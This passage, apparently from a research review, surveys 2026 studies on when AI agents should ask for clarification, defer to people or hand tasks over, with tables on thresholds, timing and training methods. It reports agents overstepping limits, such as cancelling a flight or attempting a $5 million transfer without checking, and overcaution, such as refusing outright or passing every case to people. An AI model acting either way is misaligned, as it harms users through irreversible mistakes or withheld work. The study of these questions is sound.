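The last row is the smallest but the most worrying, because the user has no reason to look for damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared partway through a task, it was already in a tool's output, so better searching would not have prevented most of them.

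The scoring gives an agent that refuses outright as much credit as one that asks, even when the task lacks one detail that the user could supply in a word. The results show how often agents stop, but not how often they would have gone on to finish the job.

#### What the agent's tools reveal

Newer models do much better on at least one kind of flawed task if their tools give them a hint. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out irreversible requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". They tested 36 earlier agents and three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, varying how many reservations matched the name and what the search tool returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking.

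| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked, but most of those still cancelled the visible reservation in at least a quarter of runs. The newest models always looked up the second reservation and never acted.

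But the newest models acted almost every time when the search gave no sign of a second reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that better judgement can't solve this. If an agent sees the same information whether one record matches or two, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks its first question. It can either ask every time, which annoys people with one booking, or never ask, which sometimes cancels the wrong flight.

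A remedy therefore has to come from the search tool, and a count works better than a note. The note made the newest models hold back just as much when there was only one reservation, whereas a count lets them act when there is one and ask when there are two. Instructing the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorise reduced how often they acted after a count of two from 54% to 9%, but it also made most of them much less likely to act when only one record existed.

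Users can also help by saying what they believe. When a user asked an agent to delete a folder and a count showed one item in it, reliable earlier agents went ahead 67% of the time. If the user added that the folder was empty, the agents went ahead only 28% of the time, apparently because they checked the claim. With the flights, a similar remark had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one", agents acted on a count of two 78% of the time, up from 65%.

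The researchers also changed a standard customer-service test by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A tool that asked for the street and returned an account only if the street matched kept task completion close to its usual level. The tool relies on customers knowing their street and giving it truthfully.

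### How sure a model must be to act alone

An agent with all the available facts may still have to make an uncertain judgement. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied when models make such decisions themselves and when they hand them to a person. They call the handover escalation, but the person who set the task makes the decision, so it is closer to deferral.

Eight models predicted recorded human choices, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which film someone preferred. Each model received a case and a hint with a stated accuracy, for instance that 91% of applicants with a certain credit score had received loans. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

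The researchers used hints of different accuracy and plotted how often each model passed on a case at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the points and took the accuracy at which it crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold. Unlike a threshold from conformal prediction, this one was not chosen by anyone or tied to an error rate.

A buyer can't infer a model's caution from its size. The large version of Qwen3.5 was more cautious than the small one, with a threshold of 81% compared with 56%. But GPT-5-nano was more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini, with a threshold of 91% compared with 53%.

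Whether a threshold is too high depends on the costs. If a person's decision costs *c* and an error costs *w*, acting alone at accuracy *p* costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average. The agent should therefore act if

*p* > 1 − *c*/*w*

If an error is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, an agent should ask for help when its chance of being right is below a threshold of 75%. As an invented example, take 1,000 cases in which agents are right 60% of the time and 1,000 in which they are right 85% of the time. Suppose each agent always asks below its own threshold and always acts alone above it, and count each decision by a person as 1 and each error as 4.

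| Threshold | Cost of the 60% cases | Cost of the 85% cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53%, like GPT-5-mini | 1,600 (acts) | 600 (acts) | 2,200 |
| 75%, the best for these costs | 1,000 (passes on) | 600 (acts) | 1,600 |
| 91%, like GPT-5-nano | 1,000 (passes on) | 1,000 (passes on) | 2,000 |

The first agent makes 550 mistakes and never asks anyone for help. The third makes none but sends all 2,000 cases to people, so it saves them no work. A company that replaced one with the other to save money could overwhelm its staff or stop hearing about difficult cases, even if it changed no settings.

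The thresholds are rough summaries. Some models' responses went up and down as accuracy rose, and for two models the fitted line didn't reach 50% even at an accuracy of 100%. The researchers measured the thresholds without telling the models the costs, so no threshold is wrong in itself.

#### Confidence without a hint

In practice, agents are rarely told how accurate they are. To estimate how accurate the models assumed they were, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hints and looked up which stated accuracy would have led the models to pass cases on at the same rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type.

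GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points on some toxic comments.

The models made better choices when they were told the costs and could reason at length. When an error cost four times as much as a person's decision, the small Qwen model made the lower-cost choice 62.0% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this to 63.9%, and letting it reason at length left it almost unchanged at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%.

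Fine-tuning the small Qwen model raised its score to 100%, including on films, which were not in the training data. But the training examples showed the model how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost and compare the result with 1. Without the hint, the model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic but still had no reliable way to estimate its own accuracy.

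### When an answer still helps

A question can also come too late. If an agent spends 30 steps building a report for calendar quarters and then learns that the user meant the company's financial year, most of those steps are wasted. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps a fully informed agent would need. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results don't depend on how well they recognised that it was missing.

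The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, for short tasks with office-style tools (MCP-Atlas) and for repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro). A task with a missing "goal" doesn't specify what to produce, and one with a missing "input" doesn't specify which data to use.

| What was missing | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
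|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repairs | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repairs | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through a task. Some of these tasks take only six steps, so the best time to ask about the goal is before the first step or just after it.

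Gulati and colleagues' results mostly contradict the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In the software repairs, even information that arrived 90% of the way through was much better than none. The clearest harm came from late input in the tool tasks, where success fell from 33% to 25%, but that is a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of task and model. The software figures are also noisy, since agents sometimes did better with late information than with complete instructions. Some repairs needed only one step, so all five moments for supplying information were the same.

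The researchers then let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 100 sessions each, on simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". The label is odd because the model did not ask in nearly half of its sessions, although agents could complete some of the tasks without the missing information.

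In the short tool tasks, questions asked 43% or 50% of the way through would be too late to supply a missing goal. But in the office tasks, where the models asked these questions, the timing of goal information made no clear difference, mainly because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions. Claude completed 11 sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3, so asking more often didn't lead to more finished work.

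### Methods for asking better questions

#### Separating the search for gaps from the work

An agent that has started a task tends to continue to the next step. Ask-or-Assume (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), a method for coding agents, therefore uses one part of the system to check whether the request leaves something out and another to write the code.

The separation helps only if the checking part finds the right gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that Ask-or-Assume often misses necessary questions because it leaves the decision to the model. Its alternative first collects a broad set of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, this method gave the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones on all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

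In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, before each action, and separately gives its confidence in the action. It must ask the user for clarification if the first rating reaches a threshold. A single confidence score would mix up these two kinds of uncertainty, since an agent can be certain how to book a hotel room while having no idea which city the user wants.

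Luo and colleagues divided the decision into more steps. Their system records which details are known, missing or contradictory, estimates what type of user it has, and then chooses whether to ask. This raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 57.9% to 88.0%. However, the system chose among the same six user types that the researchers had used to write the test, and real people don't fit neatly into those types.

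#### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Another approach, used by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, is to train a model by rewarding each question according to how far the answer shifts the model towards what the user wants. A simple alternative would be to have a second model grade the questions, but it might reward polite, well-phrased questions that are useless.

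They trained a small model, the clarifier, to work alongside an agent that handles customer requests:

1. The agent uses a tool and receives a result.
2. The clarifier reads the conversation so far and writes several candidate questions, or decides that none is needed.
3. A simulated user, who has the true goal, answers each question.
4. The software measures how probable the clarifier finds the text of the true goal before and after each answer.
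5. Training strengthens the questions that scored above the average of their group.

The reward is

*reward* = *average log probability of the goal after the answer* − *average log probability before it*

The average is over the words, or parts of words, in the goal, so that long goals don't count for more than short ones. For example, suppose the clarifier gives a typical word of "move my flight to Tuesday morning" a probability of 0.20. It asks which day the user wants, and the answer raises this to 0.30. The reward is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If it instead asks "Can you tell me more?" and the reply only adds clutter, the probability might fall to 0.19, for a reward of −0.05. The reward for not asking is 0, so the clarifier learns to stay silent when a question is unlikely to help.

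The researchers had the simulated user reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed the whole goal in response to any question, "Can you tell me more?" would have earned the highest reward.

The team trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task in the same role, and success was 23.0%. One agent's success rate was 13.2% with a clarifier trained on another model's grades and 17.8% with the one trained on information gain.

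The improvement amounts to about two more retail tasks and three more airline tasks for each agent. At least the weakest agents could not have gained much more by asking questions. One succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and only 18% when it had the user's full intentions from the start, so questions could not have prevented most of its failures.

#### Handing over as a stopping problem

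An agent can also reassess its chances of success as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the decision to hand over as an *optimal stopping* problem, a repeated choice between stopping now and spending more effort to learn more. In the paper, a small model hands over to a larger one, but the same approach could apply to handing over to a person.

Let *b* be the agent's chance of finishing correctly, *q* the chance that the helper gets it right, *g* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of a wrong result, and *k* the cost of each of the agent's *n* remaining steps. Finishing alone has an expected cost of *n* × *k* + (1 − *b*) × *L*, and handing over costs *g* + (1 − *q*) × *L*. The agent should hand over if

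*b* < *q* − *g*/*L* + *n* × *k*/*L*

With Shaikh's values of *q* = 0.90, *g* = 0.15 and *L* = 1, the threshold at the last step is 0.90 − 0.15/1 = 0.75. An agent with a 70% chance of being right should hand over, since its expected loss is 0.30 if it finishes alone and 0.25 if it hands over. At 80% it should finish. If the helper were a busy manager and *g* were 0.40, the threshold would fall to 0.50 and the agent should attempt much more by itself.

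This rule compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, a task has 40 steps, each with a penalty of 0.002. The rule's threshold at the first step is 0.828, but the agent starts with a 0.6 chance of success. The agent therefore handed over 62% of tasks after a single step.

A better policy works backwards from the last step. For each step and each possible value of *b*, it compares the penalty for handing over with the penalty for one more step plus the expected penalty of the best choice after that. Because the penalty for another step is so small, the policy hands over early only when the case is nearly hopeless, and its threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end. It handed over 40% of tasks instead of 68% and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%.

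Both policies need a good estimate of *b*. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold given by the formula, errors in the estimate add no more than

*L* × *average error in b*

to the expected cost. If the estimates are off by 0.10 on average and a mistake costs 1, the extra cost is at most 0.10 per task. It is usually lower, because an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

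An agent's worst errors are the ones it is confident about. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over in only 37% of tasks, down from 47%, although it needed more help. A more elaborate stopping rule can't correct this because it uses the same misleading estimate.

Shaikh also tested a simple version with a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks. A small coding model solved 62.3% alone. When it could hand tasks over to a larger model, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly less text in total, because the small model abandoned many failing attempts early. The amount of text understates the computation used, since the larger model needs more for each word. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong. A helper is therefore probably less accurate on the cases it receives,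 and the formula doesn't account for this because it holds *q* constant.

### How often agents stop in everyday use

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The finding doesn't establish how often agents should ask.

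Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the study, lists the most common reasons on each side:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | The agent seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

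Offering a choice of approaches is usually a way of deferring, so the agent deferred more often than it clarified vague requests. The tests described above mostly cover missing details and may neglect the questions programmers see most. In the largest category of interruptions, some people were supplying information that the agent could have asked for.

As users gain experience, they seem to stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. The interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Supervising this way may be a better use of users' attention, since they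 accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that the average number of human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less help, or people may have watched it less closely. Usage logs aren't enough to tell which, because, like the robots' logs, they miss errors that nobody noticed.

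### Users who always reply

Most of these tests replace the person with a program or recorded answers, which can make asking look more useful than it would be in a real workplace.

In the sessions where Gulati and colleagues let models ask, the simulated user replied at once with exactly the missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) simplifies further by using runs in which the agent had complete instructions to estimate what a question could achieve, which assumes that asking restores everything that was missing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the recorded human choice as correct by definition, so passing a case to a person can never lead to a mistake.

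A delayed reply could by itself change the results. Suppose an agent asks about the goal of a short tool task after 10% of its steps and keeps working, but the manager is in a meeting and replies when the agent has done 30%. Based on the timing experiment, its chance of success would be about 50% instead of 78%. The agent could wait for the reply, but that would delay the user, and the experiment's success rates don't account for waiting time.

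Simulated users can be less helpful than this. The strict user in the information-gain study withholds details when a question is vague, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete replies over several turns. ClarifyMT-Bench includes users who contradict themselves or refuse. But the researchers scripted those replies, as in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, so the wording of a question doesn't affect the reply. ClarifyMT-Bench also gives all six kinds of user equal weight, although an office may have many people who answer vaguely and few who are consistently wrong.

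Checks on a simulator can also overlook how people would respond. ClarEval uses a fixed rule to classify whether a question asks about the missing detail, and a language model's classifications of the same questions matched the rule's in 193 of 200 cases. This shows that the rule recognises relevant questions, but not that a person would understand them, know the answer or reply before the deadline.

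The instructions can make asking easier as well. *LHAW* (2026), the source of the tasks in the timing experiment, tells agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they can ask the user for it. It also warns them that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. A manager who leaves out a detail usually doesn't realise it, and so doesn't warn the agent that information may be missing.

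A more realistic test would give the simulated user a calendar, a limited memory and some chance of being wrong, with rates taken from real workplaces. It would also need some users who give false confirmations, such as saying they have checked the bank details when they have only glanced at the invoice.
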